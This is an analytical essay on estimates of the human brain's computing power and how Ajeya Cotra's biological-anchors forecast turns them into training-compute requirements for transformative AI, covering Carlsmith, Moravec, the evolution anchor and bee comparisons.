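The method can also overshoot badly. He imagined applying it to Nvidia's V100, an AI chip, as if nobody understood how it worked. The V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and each can switch about 10^9 times a second. Counting each switch as 1 FLOP gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times too high, because the chip actually does about 10^14. Groups of neurons often seem to act together to represent a few quantities, so counting every signal in the brain could be the same kind of mistake.

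### What the experts told Carlsmith

Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts, most of them neuroscientists, and found no consensus. Anthony Zador believed that simple models, in which a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold, capture what a neuron contributes. Several others expected models simpler than Hodgkin–Huxley to be adequate, and Carlsmith thought that many computational neuroscientists with an opinion would agree.

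Eric Jonas thought that dendrites might add between one and five orders of magnitude to the computing power a simple model needs. Konrad Kording suggested that the brain might learn by adjusting the channels in a neuron's membrane, which far outnumber its synapses. Erik De Schutter said that many of the field's usual simplifications have no solid scientific basis and are just how people do things. Eve Marder raised the more basic problem that nobody knows what a circuit is doing in most parts of the brain, so nobody can say which details matter.

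Stephen Larson works on OpenWorm, a project to simulate a worm with only 302 neurons. Researchers have had a map of the worm's neural connections since 1986, yet Larson said that no model captured even half of its nervous system's behaviour. He doubted that very simple models of neurons would be enough. Carlsmith didn't think a shortage of computing power had held the project back, so the failure is better evidence of missing knowledge than of how many FLOP/s are needed. It's still a reason to distrust confident estimates for the human brain, which has about 300 million times as many neurons.

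Carlsmith warned that the experts he spoke to probably leaned towards low estimates because of how he had found them. He relied on their intuitions as well as on published results. The experts' general preference for simple models is therefore weaker evidence than a survey of the field would be.

### Moravec's retina, twenty years later

The functional method comes from Moravec's retina calculation, which Carlsmith cites as its source. He also cites Merkle's version and two estimates from Kurzweil's 2005 book. Kurzweil got 10^14 calculations a second by scaling up from programs that work out where a sound is coming from, and 10^15 by scaling up from a simulation of part of the cerebellum.

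Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, provided a newer example. He compared parts of the brain with AI systems that do similar work in recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would probably match or exceed the whole brain.

Carlsmith gave all these estimates less weight than the mechanistic ones, because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain and because it was uncertain how much computing it takes to reproduce everything the retina does. Moravec's programs needed about 1,000 instructions a second for each fibre of the optic nerve. Some recent neural networks that predict how retinal cells respond to natural images need 10^7 FLOP/s or more per cell, at least ten thousand times as much.

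The comparison isn't quite fair to Moravec, because predicting the exact pattern of a cell's activity is harder than detecting an edge. An efficient program might also need much less computing power than these networks. For a similar reason, Carlsmith treated their high numbers as weak evidence. But the networks still show that Moravec's figure for the retina, the part of his estimate that had seemed secure, depends on what one thinks the retina is for.

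Carlsmith re-examined the history less carefully than the science. He attributes the figure of 10^14 to Moravec's 1988 book, but the book gave 10^13 and the higher figure dates from 1998. The error does not affect his conclusions.

### A ceiling from physics

The limit method uses Landauer's principle, according to which erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. At body temperature:

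minimum energy = k × T × ln 2 = (1.38 × 10^-23) × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. A brain that uses 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Sandberg made this kind of calculation in 2016 and got about 2 × 10^22, because he used a smaller minimum energy. If each FLOP needed to imitate the brain corresponds to at least one erased bit in the brain itself, the same number is a ceiling on the FLOP/s required.

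Merkle also derived his ceiling from the brain's energy supply, but it was much lower because a real nerve impulse uses more than a million times the physical minimum energy. Landauer's principle doesn't depend on how neurons work. But getting from bits erased to FLOP required takes a further argument, which Carlsmith didn't consider conclusive. He thought the requirement was unlikely to exceed the Landauer ceiling, partly because his other methods gave lower numbers.

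For the communication method, Carlsmith reported AI Impacts' estimate of roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, converted from TEPS. He said he hadn't vetted estimates of this kind and mentioned them mainly to encourage further work.

### What 10^15 means

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. His best guess for the computing power needed to run one particular type of brain model was also around 10^15, the middle of his range in orders of magnitude.

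By his own account, "more likely than not" could leave nearly a 50% chance that 10^15 isn't enough. The figure also isn't an estimate of the minimum needed, since someone might find a far more efficient way to perform the same tasks. Cotra used 10^15 as a starting point for her calculations, where it represented what a machine would actually need.

Computers that fast were already affordable in 2020. Ten V100s, at about $10,000 each, would reach 10^15 FLOP/s for about $100,000, ignoring memory and the difficulty of making them work together. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, exceeded the top of the range. A forecaster who applied Moravec's method to Carlsmith's numbers would have concluded that the hardware had arrived. Carlsmith did not, because somebody still had to create and train the software.

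In his 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, Alexander mainly faults her assumptions about algorithms, which doesn't affect Carlsmith's range. An AI system that matched people while using much less than 10^13 FLOP/s would show that the brain's computing power overstates what AI needs, but it wouldn't show that Carlsmith had misjudged the brain. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed a better test of his estimate, which is to teach a single living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could learn this. If one did, that would be strong evidence against simple models of the neuron.

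### Inherited or derived afresh

The answer differs from one method to the next:

| Method | Earlier work that Carlsmith cites | What he did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Synapse counts by Merkle, Bostrom and Kurzweil; AI Impacts' firing rate | Rejected the high firing rates, adopted most of AI Impacts' range, and made his own estimate of the cost per signal |
| Functional | Moravec's and Merkle's retina calculations; Kurzweil's estimates from hearing and the cerebellum | Examined the approach and gave it less weight |
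| Limit | Sandberg's calculation from Landauer's principle | Used it as a probable ceiling |
| Communication | AI Impacts' conversion from TEPS | Reported it without vetting it |

The communication estimate is the only one Carlsmith took from earlier work without examining it, and he barely used it. He also took the functional method from earlier work, but he examined it. He built the mechanistic estimate, which matters most, largely from neuroscience papers and interviews, so it's closer to a new derivation. His 10^15 falls between Moravec's 10^14 and Kurzweil's 10^16, but he didn't get it by averaging them or adjusting either one.

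The evidence for a completely separate origin is weaker. Amodei supplied the initial arguments, the names of the two main methods and the figure of 1 FLOP per signal, but this doesn't show where he got the idea of comparing brains and computers. He could have worked it out from a textbook, since multiplying synapses by signals is an obvious approach, or read about it in Kurzweil or Bostrom. Carlsmith introduces his question by describing Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts, then explains that brain estimates play a different role in Cotra's work.

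Open Philanthropy therefore did more than copy Moravec's number, but it can fairly be criticised for relying so heavily on a few people's judgement about which details of the brain matter. Carlsmith acknowledged this, and his range of four orders of magnitude reflects some of the uncertainty. The true figure could still be well outside that range, depending on how much computing the dendrites do.

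## From running a brain to training a model

Carlsmith estimated how much computing power it takes to run a machine that can do what a brain does, but Cotra needed to know how much computation it would take to produce one. Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom all allowed time for finding the software, from about nine years for Kurzweil to as many as 28 for Moravec, but none of them estimated how many operations that work would use.

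Moravec and Bostrom did describe something like training, and their figures allow a rough calculation of the computation involved, which neither published. Moravec's factory supercomputer is a thousand times as powerful as his robot. If the robot matches his brain estimate of 10^14 instructions a second, the supercomputer does 10^17 a second, or about 3 × 10^24 in a year. If Bostrom's childlike machine learns for twenty years, it does 6 × 10^22 operations at his lower estimate of the brain's speed and 6 × 10^25 at his upper one.

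These results are all within a factor of a hundred of 10^24, Cotra's figure for the computation a human brain does while growing up. That figure is one of her six biological anchors, but she gave it only 5% of her probability because she expected a machine to need far more experience than a person. Her middle estimate is about thirty billion times higher than 10^24.

### The training formula

Cotra used one formula for four of the six anchors:

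training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- **F** is the model's running compute, in FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, this is about three or four words.
- **H** is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience that make up one useful data point.
- **P** is the number of parameters in the model.
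- **K and α** are constants that say how many data points a model with P parameters needs. Cotra estimated them from theory and from experiments on existing networks. In a worked example she used K = 1,700 and α = 0.8.

F × H is the cost of one data point, and K × P^α is the number of data points.

For F, Cotra used a central value of 10^16, ten times her brain estimate, to allow for designs worse than the brain's. She then worked out P from the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, where each parameter typically accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP per input. She thought a model would have to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second to keep pace with a person. People speak about 2.5 words a second, read about four, and react to events in about a quarter of a second.

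She also compared parameters with synapses, using AI Impacts' range of 0.1 to 2 signals a second, which she took from Carlsmith's study. Together these figures give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 10^16 FLOP per second would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She settled on about 3 × 10^14, within Carlsmith's range for the number of synapses in the brain.

With these central values and a horizon of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, the calculation is:

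data points = 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14

training FLOP = 10^16 × 32,000 × (6.5 × 10^14) ≈ 2 × 10^35

Cotra multiplied whole probability distributions instead of single values, and her median for this case was somewhat lower, at 3 × 10^34.

Training computation is proportional to the horizon H. A year contains about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so lengthening the horizon from one second to one year multiplies the computation by the same factor, even with the same model and number of data points.

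### Why the horizon might be long

A model that predicts the next word gets feedback after every word, while a model that runs a company might not get feedback on a decision for years. Epoch AI describes the horizon as roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse.

Cotra thought that models with short horizons could do more than 5% of the economically valuable labour that people do, including customer service, routine programming and repetitive factory jobs. But she doubted that a short horizon would be enough for a transformative model, which would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person.

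Existing systems learned far less efficiently than people. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft program, on 400,000 subjective years of play, while professional players train for a few years. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read. The standard training method had been in use for decades without becoming dramatically more efficient, so Cotra didn't expect researchers to design a human-like learning method by hand. She thought they would more likely use the standard method to train a model that developed its own efficient way of learning, which researchers call meta-learning.

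She argued that evolution had done something similar. Natural selection improved animals' ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations, and the average generation probably lasted months or years. If it takes a whole life to tell which of two similar animals learns better, it might take about as long to compare two similar models.

Cotra illustrated the cost of training with a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, running at 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. Training it would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost about $200 million, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had done it. (She prints 10^11 parameters in the calculation, but her total requires the 3 × 10^9 that she gives just before it.)

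Under this explanation, the poor results of meta-learning up to 2020 don't count against the long-horizon view, but they are only weak evidence for it. A small model trained over short horizons would fail at the game if Cotra was right, but also if nobody knew how to do meta-learning at any scale.

### Why it might be much shorter

Cotra gave nearly as much space to ways to avoid a long horizon. Human trainers can immediately reward a model for behaviour they expect to have benefits later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. Researchers can also train a model to take short steps of reasoning, chain many steps together to reach a difficult decision, and then train the model to imitate the result. DeepMind's Go programs learned roughly this way.

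Long-term skills may also be simple. In one of Cotra's examples, a simulated body has to learn to walk and to go left. It can judge its walking at each step, but the reward for going left comes only after 10,000 steps. Learning the direction takes very few examples. If one data point in a thousand concerns direction and the rest concern walking, the average horizon is only about 11 steps. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty. Its fast fighting made up for its mediocre long-term strategy.

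Cotra made a simple model of how a mixture of horizons might average out. Some fraction q of the data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to ten-second skills, and so on, with whatever is left at the end going to skills with a billion-second horizon. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which is about 150,000 times as long, and the training computation rises in proportion.

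Nobody had measured anything like q for a transformative task. Cotra says she began her investigation inclined to think that long horizons would dominate the computation needed for training, and ended it very uncertain. She called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought any value from one second to several years was plausible. She also expected the workarounds to improve, making a horizon of a few minutes more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. Her distribution for horizon length didn't change with the year, although she wrote that it would in a more accurate model.

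### The six anchors

Cotra divided the possible horizons into three ranges, each covering a factor of a thousand, and treated them as separate anchors. The table lists all six anchors from the lowest median to the highest, assuming training with 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation of one brain over 32 years, raised about a thousandfold | 10^28 | 5% |
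| Neural network, short horizon | Formula, with H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Formula, with 7.5 × 10^8 parameters and H from 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Formula, with H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Formula, with H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
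| None of these is enough | No estimate | No estimate | 10% |

Cotra's draft and Epoch AI differ on some figures. Cotra's text starts the long range at 8.8 hours, which must be a slip if the range covers a factor of a thousand. Epoch AI starts it at a million seconds, or about 12 days. Epoch AI gives the short and long horizons weights of 15% and 20%, the reverse of Cotra's, and puts their medians at 10^32 and 10^37. The medians should rise about a thousandfold with each step in horizon. Figures near 3 × 10^31 and 3 × 10^37 would fit that pattern, so the two sets of medians may differ only in rounding.

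**Lifetime.** A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, about 32 years, does 10^24 FLOP. This was only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar. Cotra set the median for this anchor about a thousand times higher, at 10^27, and a later adjustment raised it to 10^28. She called the factor of a thousand "somewhat arbitrary", but she had two reasons for a large increase. Existing models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and babies may be born with knowledge of faces, language and objects that a machine would have to learn.

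**Genome.** The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, and evolution found the brain by searching through genomes of about this size. The genome anchor therefore assumes a model that runs at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second but has only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte. Each parameter would have to control more than ten million FLOP every subjective second. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a model quickly, since existing networks use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input.

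She was more sympathetic to another interpretation, that the genome indicates how many long-horizon data points an ordinary network would need, but she found evidence against that too. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's, so her video game model would need roughly 7.5 × 10^8 data points of one hour each, and training would cost less than $3 million. Researchers could easily have afforded this, yet nobody had built such a model.

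**Evolution.** Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10^16 seconds, by the computation that all nervous systems did each second. For the second number she used nematodes, a group of tiny worms. She assumed that 10^21 of them were alive at any time and that each did about 10^4 FLOP/s:

10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP

The seven billion people alive in 2020 would have added about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as all the nematodes. But far fewer people were alive for most of history, while Cotra thought the number of animals with tiny nervous systems had probably stayed about the same.

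She spent less time on this anchor than on any other. She thought people could improve on evolution, for example by using smaller populations, which would lower the requirement. But she might also have left out some of evolution's computation, such as any from before true neurons evolved. She treated the two as cancelling out and kept the median at 10^41, which she called "an easy fudge".

### Ruling out what was already affordable

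Hardware that did 10^15 FLOP/s was already affordable in 2020, yet no such machine had matched a person. This is a serious problem for the view that human-level AI will follow soon after brain-scale hardware. It is much less serious for Cotra, whose threshold is the total computation needed to train a model. A 10^15 FLOP/s computer would take about a trillion years to do the 3 × 10^34 FLOP in her medium-horizon estimate.

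A version of the objection still applies to the low end of Cotra's range. The lifetime anchor implied a substantial chance that AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP would have been enough to train transformative AI, and a large chance that a budget between $30 million and $1 billion would have been enough. Many companies could have spent that much. Cotra argued that if it were enough, one of them would probably have trained transformative AI already, or at least models with a massive effect on the economy.

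She therefore cut the low end off every distribution:

- Below 10^23 FLOP, she set the probability to about zero.
- Between 10^23 and 10^27, she reduced it, by less and less as the amount rose.
- Above 10^27, which would have cost about $10 billion at her optimistic 2020 price, she left it alone.

The cut-off removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. The other anchors lost less than 5% each.

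The argument assumes that companies knew what to try. If transformative AI had needed only 10^25 FLOP but also an idea that nobody had thought of, the market would have looked the same in 2020. Cotra avoids part of this problem by defining the requirement in terms of what researchers could achieve with two to five years of work. But no company had spent two to five years and $100 million on every promising design, so her decision to reduce the probability gradually above 10^23 FLOP seems right.

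Another danger is that a forecaster could repeat the procedure every few years. Each time AI failed to arrive, the forecaster would rule out the amounts of computation that had become affordable and move the forecast later, without ever counting the method as wrong. Cotra partly guarded against this by treating an anchor that lost probability as less credible, which is one of her reasons for giving the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. Applying the same rule after each failure would reduce the weight of the lower anchors until hardly any was left.

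### How she chose the weights

Cotra set several of the weights by estimating the probability that a given amount of computation, or less, would be enough. She put this probability at 80% for the long-horizon anchor and 90% for the evolution anchor. She gave the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors a combined weight of 35% and the medium-horizon anchor 30%, which left 15% for the long-horizon anchor and 10% for the evolution anchor.

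Cotra based the 90% on a comparison of AI with animals. She estimated that all of AlphaStar's training used less computation than evolution did in one second. If AI researchers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, probably something like tiny jellyfish. But AI systems could already recognise objects and control movement, abilities that evolution had needed vastly more computation to produce. Cotra thought someone could defend a 25% chance that even evolution's computation wouldn't be enough, but she couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%.

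She regarded the long horizon as a "naive default" that was probably too high. It assumes a model ten times the size of a brain, data requirements that grow as they do for existing networks, and no shortcuts. She thought shortcuts were likely to reduce a horizon of several months by two or three orders of magnitude, which would put it in the medium range. Reaching the short range would take a reduction of five or six orders of magnitude.

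The anchors below the medium horizon have a combined weight of 35%, as do those above it if we include the chance that no anchor is enough. The combined median is therefore close to the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34. Cotra says the weights depend on intuitions that may differ from person to person. Moving 20 percentage points from the short to the long horizon would leave only 15% below the medium horizon.

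### Earlier counts of evolution's computation

The evolution anchor has the clearest forerunners, because other people had already asked how much computation it took to produce intelligence. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky recalls an estimate from around 2006 of about 10^43 operations, a hundred times Cotra's figure. That is fairly close for a calculation with so many guesses, but he doesn't name who made the estimate, so the original can't be compared with hers.

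Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How hard is artificial intelligence?*, examined the argument that engineers should be able to build human-level AI because evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence. They doubted that anyone could soon repeat evolution on a computer, because matching all of its computation would take more than a century of progress at the pace of Moore's law. Over a century, computing power grows by 15 orders of magnitude if it doubles every two years and by 20 if it doubles every eighteen months. Cotra similarly put her evolution anchor almost 20 orders of magnitude above what anyone could reasonably afford in 2020.

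Shulman and Bostrom were mainly concerned with a different problem, which is that people can only find themselves on a planet where intelligent life evolved, however unlikely that was. Suppose evolution produces intelligence on only one in a million Earth-like planets. The inhabitants of that planet would still see a history in which evolution succeeded, but anyone trying to repeat the process would expect to need a million attempts, which would raise the computation required from 10^41 FLOP to 10^47. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that this problem could be wholly or partly resolved, depending on disputed questions about how to reason from one's own existence.

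Bostrom returned to the evolutionary argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Cotra's calculation doesn't allow for this kind of luck. The 10% chance she gives to no anchor being enough might cover some of it, but she gives other reasons for that figure.

It isn't clear that Cotra took her count from any of these people. She cites a blog post for the number of animals and an online database of when species diverged for the age of the first neurons. She cites no earlier total. Shulman could have passed the idea on to Open Philanthropy, but the numbers appear to be Cotra's own.

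The earlier authors also used the count differently from Cotra. In 2006, one of them took it as a sign that AI was a long way off, whereas Cotra treated it as close to an upper limit and put most of her probability on ways of producing intelligence that need less computation.

### The 2023 review of the evolution anchor

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects criticisms of this anchor and works out how much each would change it. Ahuja and Schmidt wrote the review over two months in a mentorship programme connected with Epoch AI. The table shows the criticisms that included numbers, along with the review's own estimate.

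| Proposed change | Proposed by | Resulting FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Add a simulated world for the animals to live in | Nuño Sempere | Still about 10^41 |
| Convert the energy Earth receives from the Sun into computation | Ege Erdil | 10^45 |
| Allow for the chance that human evolution was lucky | Ege Erdil | 10^41 to 10^47 |
| Simulate living things and their surroundings atom by atom | A blogger called Meandering Moose | 10^60 |
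| Convert the Sun's energy at the efficiency of a human body or brain | Ahuja and Schmidt | At most 2 × 10^40 or 6 × 10^40 |

Sempere objects that Cotra counted only the computation inside nervous systems, although animals also need a world to learn from. Running the hardware for the video game Minecraft for a billion years would add only about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Hardware for simulating the atmosphere would add about 4 × 10^29, or more to cover the whole Earth. Both are tiny next to Cotra's 10^41. The extra computation would matter only if the world had to be enormously more detailed, and Ahuja and Schmidt gave up trying to work out how much detail would be enough.

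The atom-by-atom figure assumes that simulating one atom for one second takes 1 FLOP, which the reviewers considered far too low. They also pointed out that many atoms in a human body have nothing to do with intelligence. The estimate is most useful for showing that the count has no natural limit once it includes more than neurons.

Erdil began with Earth's energy budget of 4 × 10^24 joules a year and Landauer's principle, which Carlsmith had used for a single brain. He then reduced the result by about eleven orders of magnitude, because real processes are far less efficient than physics allows and most sunlight doesn't drive evolution. To correct for the possibility that evolution got lucky on Earth, he used a model by Robin Hanson of how often advanced civilisations appear, and concluded that the correction was probably no more than a factor of a million. He thought it might not be needed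 if the abilities that matter all appeared in the last ten million years.

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Landauer's minimum with the energy that people use per FLOP. They reasoned that this should still give an upper limit, because the average joule of sunlight does less computation than a joule in a human brain. Their description doesn't fully explain their numbers. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts does 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that rate, a billion years of Erdil's energy budget would provide 2 × 10^47 FLOP, about three million times their higher figure. Their calculation must therefore include other large reductions, and the reliability of the limit depends on them.

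Even if they are right, lowering the anchor from 10^41 to 2 × 10^40 makes little difference, because the change is only a factor of five and the anchor has a weight of 10%. Larger changes would matter more at the far end of the forecast, because Cotra assumed that transformative AI wouldn't arrive this century if it needed more computation than the evolution anchor. The review also reports Marius Hobbhahn's suggestion to reduce the anchor's weight to 3%, since the methods people use to train networks are more efficient than evolution.

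### How much of the estimate is biological

The brain estimate affects all of Cotra's anchors, as Ahuja and Schmidt observe, but some depend on it much more than others. The table shows how the training total changes when one input becomes ten times larger.

| Input made ten times larger | Lifetime | Neural network | Genome | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain estimate | 10 times | About 60 times | 10 times | 10 times |
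| Horizon length | No change | 10 times | 10 times | No change |

A larger brain estimate raises the training computation in the neural network anchors in two ways. The model takes more computation to run, and it has more parameters, so it needs more data. If the estimate is ten times larger, the total rises by a factor of 10 × 10^0.8, or about 63. The evolution anchor barely depends on the human brain estimate, but an error in the computation per synapse would change it, because Cotra also estimated a worm's FLOP/s from its synapses.

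This makes Cotra's forecast more sensitive to the brain estimate than Moravec's was. A tenfold error in that estimate moved Moravec's date by 3.3 doublings of computing power. In the neural network anchors, to which Cotra gives 65% of the weight, the same error moves the date by about six doublings. Carlsmith's range of four orders of magnitude for the brain's computing power becomes a range of about seven for the computation needed to train a model.

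Horizon length matters even more. It ranges from one second to 32 years, or nine orders of magnitude, and Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom had no comparable term in their calculations. The range is partly based on biology, since Cotra chose the upper end to exceed the time a human ancestor took to grow up and have children. But where a transformative model falls in this range depends on how people train it.

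The data requirement is also new. Earlier authors couldn't have estimated K and α, because nobody had trained networks of many sizes and compared how much data they needed. The estimate still requires a large extrapolation, since Cotra's transformative model has 100,000 times as many parameters as her video game model. It needs 10,000 times as many data points if α is 0.8, and 100,000 times as many if α is 1. Training therefore takes ten times as much compute with the higher value of α.

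Epoch AI notes that the neural network anchors don't correspond to any biological process, and that it might be more accurate to describe them as the computation needed to train a model as good as the brain. Yudkowsky complains that each forecaster replaces one biological number with another. His complaint therefore fits the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors, which together have 25% of the weight. Most of Cotra's estimate depends on one biological number and several from machine learning, which answers part of his complaint. The estimate is still imprecise. Her short- and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, or about 23 doublings, and better measurements of the brain would do almost nothing to narrow the gap.

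## Whether brain-scale computation gives brain-level ability

Even a perfect measurement of the brain's computation would help a forecaster only if people can make a machine with that much computation about as able as a brain. A weak version of this premise is that a suitable program exists. Forecasting a date requires a stronger version, that people will write or train the program soon after they can afford the hardware.

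Carlsmith claimed only the weak form, since his estimates assumed that somebody already had the right software.

Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, made the weak form true almost by definition. He rated animals and machines by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic their behaviour, so a computer with a person's rating can mimic a person. Nobody had a program that mimicked a person, so he couldn't measure a person's rating directly. He estimated it from his retina calculation, and he still needed evidence that the estimate was right.

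Kurzweil and Bostrom expected neuroscience to help supply the software. Moravec and Cotra looked for support in existing machines, which they compared with animals.

### Moravec's insects and chess machines

Until 1990, AI programs ran on about 1 MIPS, which Moravec considered insect-level. By 1997, personal computers had passed 100 MIPS, and machines could now read text, recognise speech and drive across the country. Moravec made similar comparisons with guppies and mice.

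The timing suggests that a shortage of computing power had held AI back. It doesn't show that a 1 MIPS machine was as able as an insect, because insects don't read text and the robots of 1990 couldn't live like insects. To show that, Moravec would have needed to choose in advance a list of things insects do and score robots on each.

A later comparison with mice counts against the strong form. A mouse has about a thousandth as many neurons as a person, so scaling down Moravec's estimate gives roughly 10^11 instructions a second for a mouse. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card does about 800 times that, though it has only about a quarter of the memory that Moravec's rule would give a mouse. Yet when the card went on sale in 2022, no machine could build a nest, forage for food and care for its young. Moravec could reply that nobody had written the software, but the strong form claims that somebody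 would.

Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue beat Kasparov using special chips that Moravec rated at 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of his estimate for a human brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and concluded that the match supported the estimate.

This check could hardly have failed. If Deep Blue had won with a thousandth of a brain's power, Moravec could have put Kasparov's efficiency at a thousandth. Only a machine that needed more than a whole brain's power to win would have counted against his argument.

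Later software also changes the efficiency estimate enormously. In Hippke's simulations, Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a desktop chip from 1994. Moravec put personal computers at 10 MIPS in 1993 and 30 MIPS in 1995, so Stockfish would have needed at most 1/100,000 of Deep Blue's computing power. By Moravec's reasoning, Kasparov's efficiency would then be less than one in three million. Some of that gap may come from how Moravec converted the speed of Deep Blue's special-purpose chips into MIPS. But if the same level of play can imply such different efficiencies, it can't confirm an estimate of the brain's power.

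### Cotra's bees

Cotra compared the AI models of 2020 with bees and mice. Her best-known comparison, of DeepMind's StarCraft program with a honeybee, relied on an intuition that the two were about equally impressive.

That is in some tension with her objection to forecasts based on how impressive AI seems. She told Filan that some people think AI has automated 0.1% of jobs and is a thousand years from finishing, while others think it has solved vision, hearing, movement and language and is a couple of years away. She preferred biological anchors because they give forecasters something a little more measurable to argue about. But she used the animal comparisons only to help decide how much more computation a machine would need than a brain.

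Cotra made a related claim that computer vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks while using a similar amount of computation. An Open Philanthropy intern who posts as guicost tested this claim in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, using a measurement rather than an impression.

The bee data came from a 2004 experiment in which a bee entered a maze, saw a sample picture, and then chose among four others, one of which led to sugar water. The correct picture was identical to the sample in training, but in the hardest test it only belonged to the same category, such as landscapes or star-shaped flowers. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

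For the machine, guicost used a 2019 model that sorts small pictures into five categories after seeing one example of each. It was right 72.8% of the time. The intern estimated that the bees would have scored about 55% with five choices. Other models did better still, but this one came closest to the bees, so the comparison could focus on computation:

model: about 2 × 10^7 FLOP per picture

bee: 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s × 5 seconds = 2 × 10^10 FLOP per picture

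The bee therefore used about a thousand times as much computation. The estimate of the bee's rate applies Carlsmith's method to a billion synapses and a million neurons, then counts only the roughly one-third of the brain that handles vision and learning. The five-second decision time is a guess, because the experimenters didn't report how long a choice took. If a bee decides in one second, the ratio falls to 200.

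Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on AI alignment, thought the comparison with bees favoured the machine. Bees also use their eyes to detect movement and judge distance, and a bee may land on the wrong picture because it wants to do something else. He guessed that a fair ratio for transformative AI was about 20. The bees also learned from far fewer examples, and nobody had trained them to sort pictures by category. Another commenter pointed out that the comparison leaves out the computation used to train the model, which is most of the total.

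The intern concluded that the result broadly supported Cotra's approach, since a factor of a thousand was comparable to the uncertainty in the brain estimates. The intern would have considered the approach suspect only if the gap had been much larger, which is a generous standard. Putting the thousandfold difference into Cotra's model moved her median from about 2050 to about 2035, but the intern recommended moving it only to 2045.

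The comparison also depends on which tasks are chosen. guicost rejected arithmetic as a test because people use a few quadrillion times more computation than a desktop computer to add numbers, and evolution never selected them for it. Excluding arithmetic is reasonable for judging how efficient brains are. But evolution didn't select people for accounting or programming either, and a transformative model would have to do that kind of work. Leaving out tasks that brains do inefficiently therefore overstates how much computation machines need.

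### Christiano's comparison of technology with nature

Cotra's tenfold allowance combines two adjustments, which she explained to Filan. A transformative model doesn't have to do everything a brain does, so it might need ten times less computation. But human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than nature's, so it might need a hundred times more:

1/10 × 100 = 10

Filan asked how blind evolution could beat intelligent engineers. Cotra answered that evolution had billions of years to work on eyes, while a tiny fraction of humanity had worked on cameras for about a century.

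The second adjustment draws on a short, informal comparison by Christiano of human devices with their natural counterparts:

| Device | Counterpart | Measure | Device's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Energy use | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy use | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Solar panel | Plant | Efficiency at capturing sunlight | Up to 10 times better |
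| Solar panel | Plant | Time to repay the energy spent making it | 10,000 times worse |
| Plant that turns electricity into fuel | Liver | Time to repay the energy spent making it | 100 times worse |
| V100 chip | Brain | FLOP per unit of energy | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Camera sensor | Eye | Performance for a given power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
| Moving machine | Animal | Energy use | 100 times worse |

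Christiano thought the typical gap between human-made devices and their biological counterparts was two to three orders of magnitude in energy or mass, and that manufacturing costs added another two to four. Many of the inputs are guesses. For example, a dialysis machine averages about 170 watts, but he estimated that a kidney uses half a watt based on its share of body weight.

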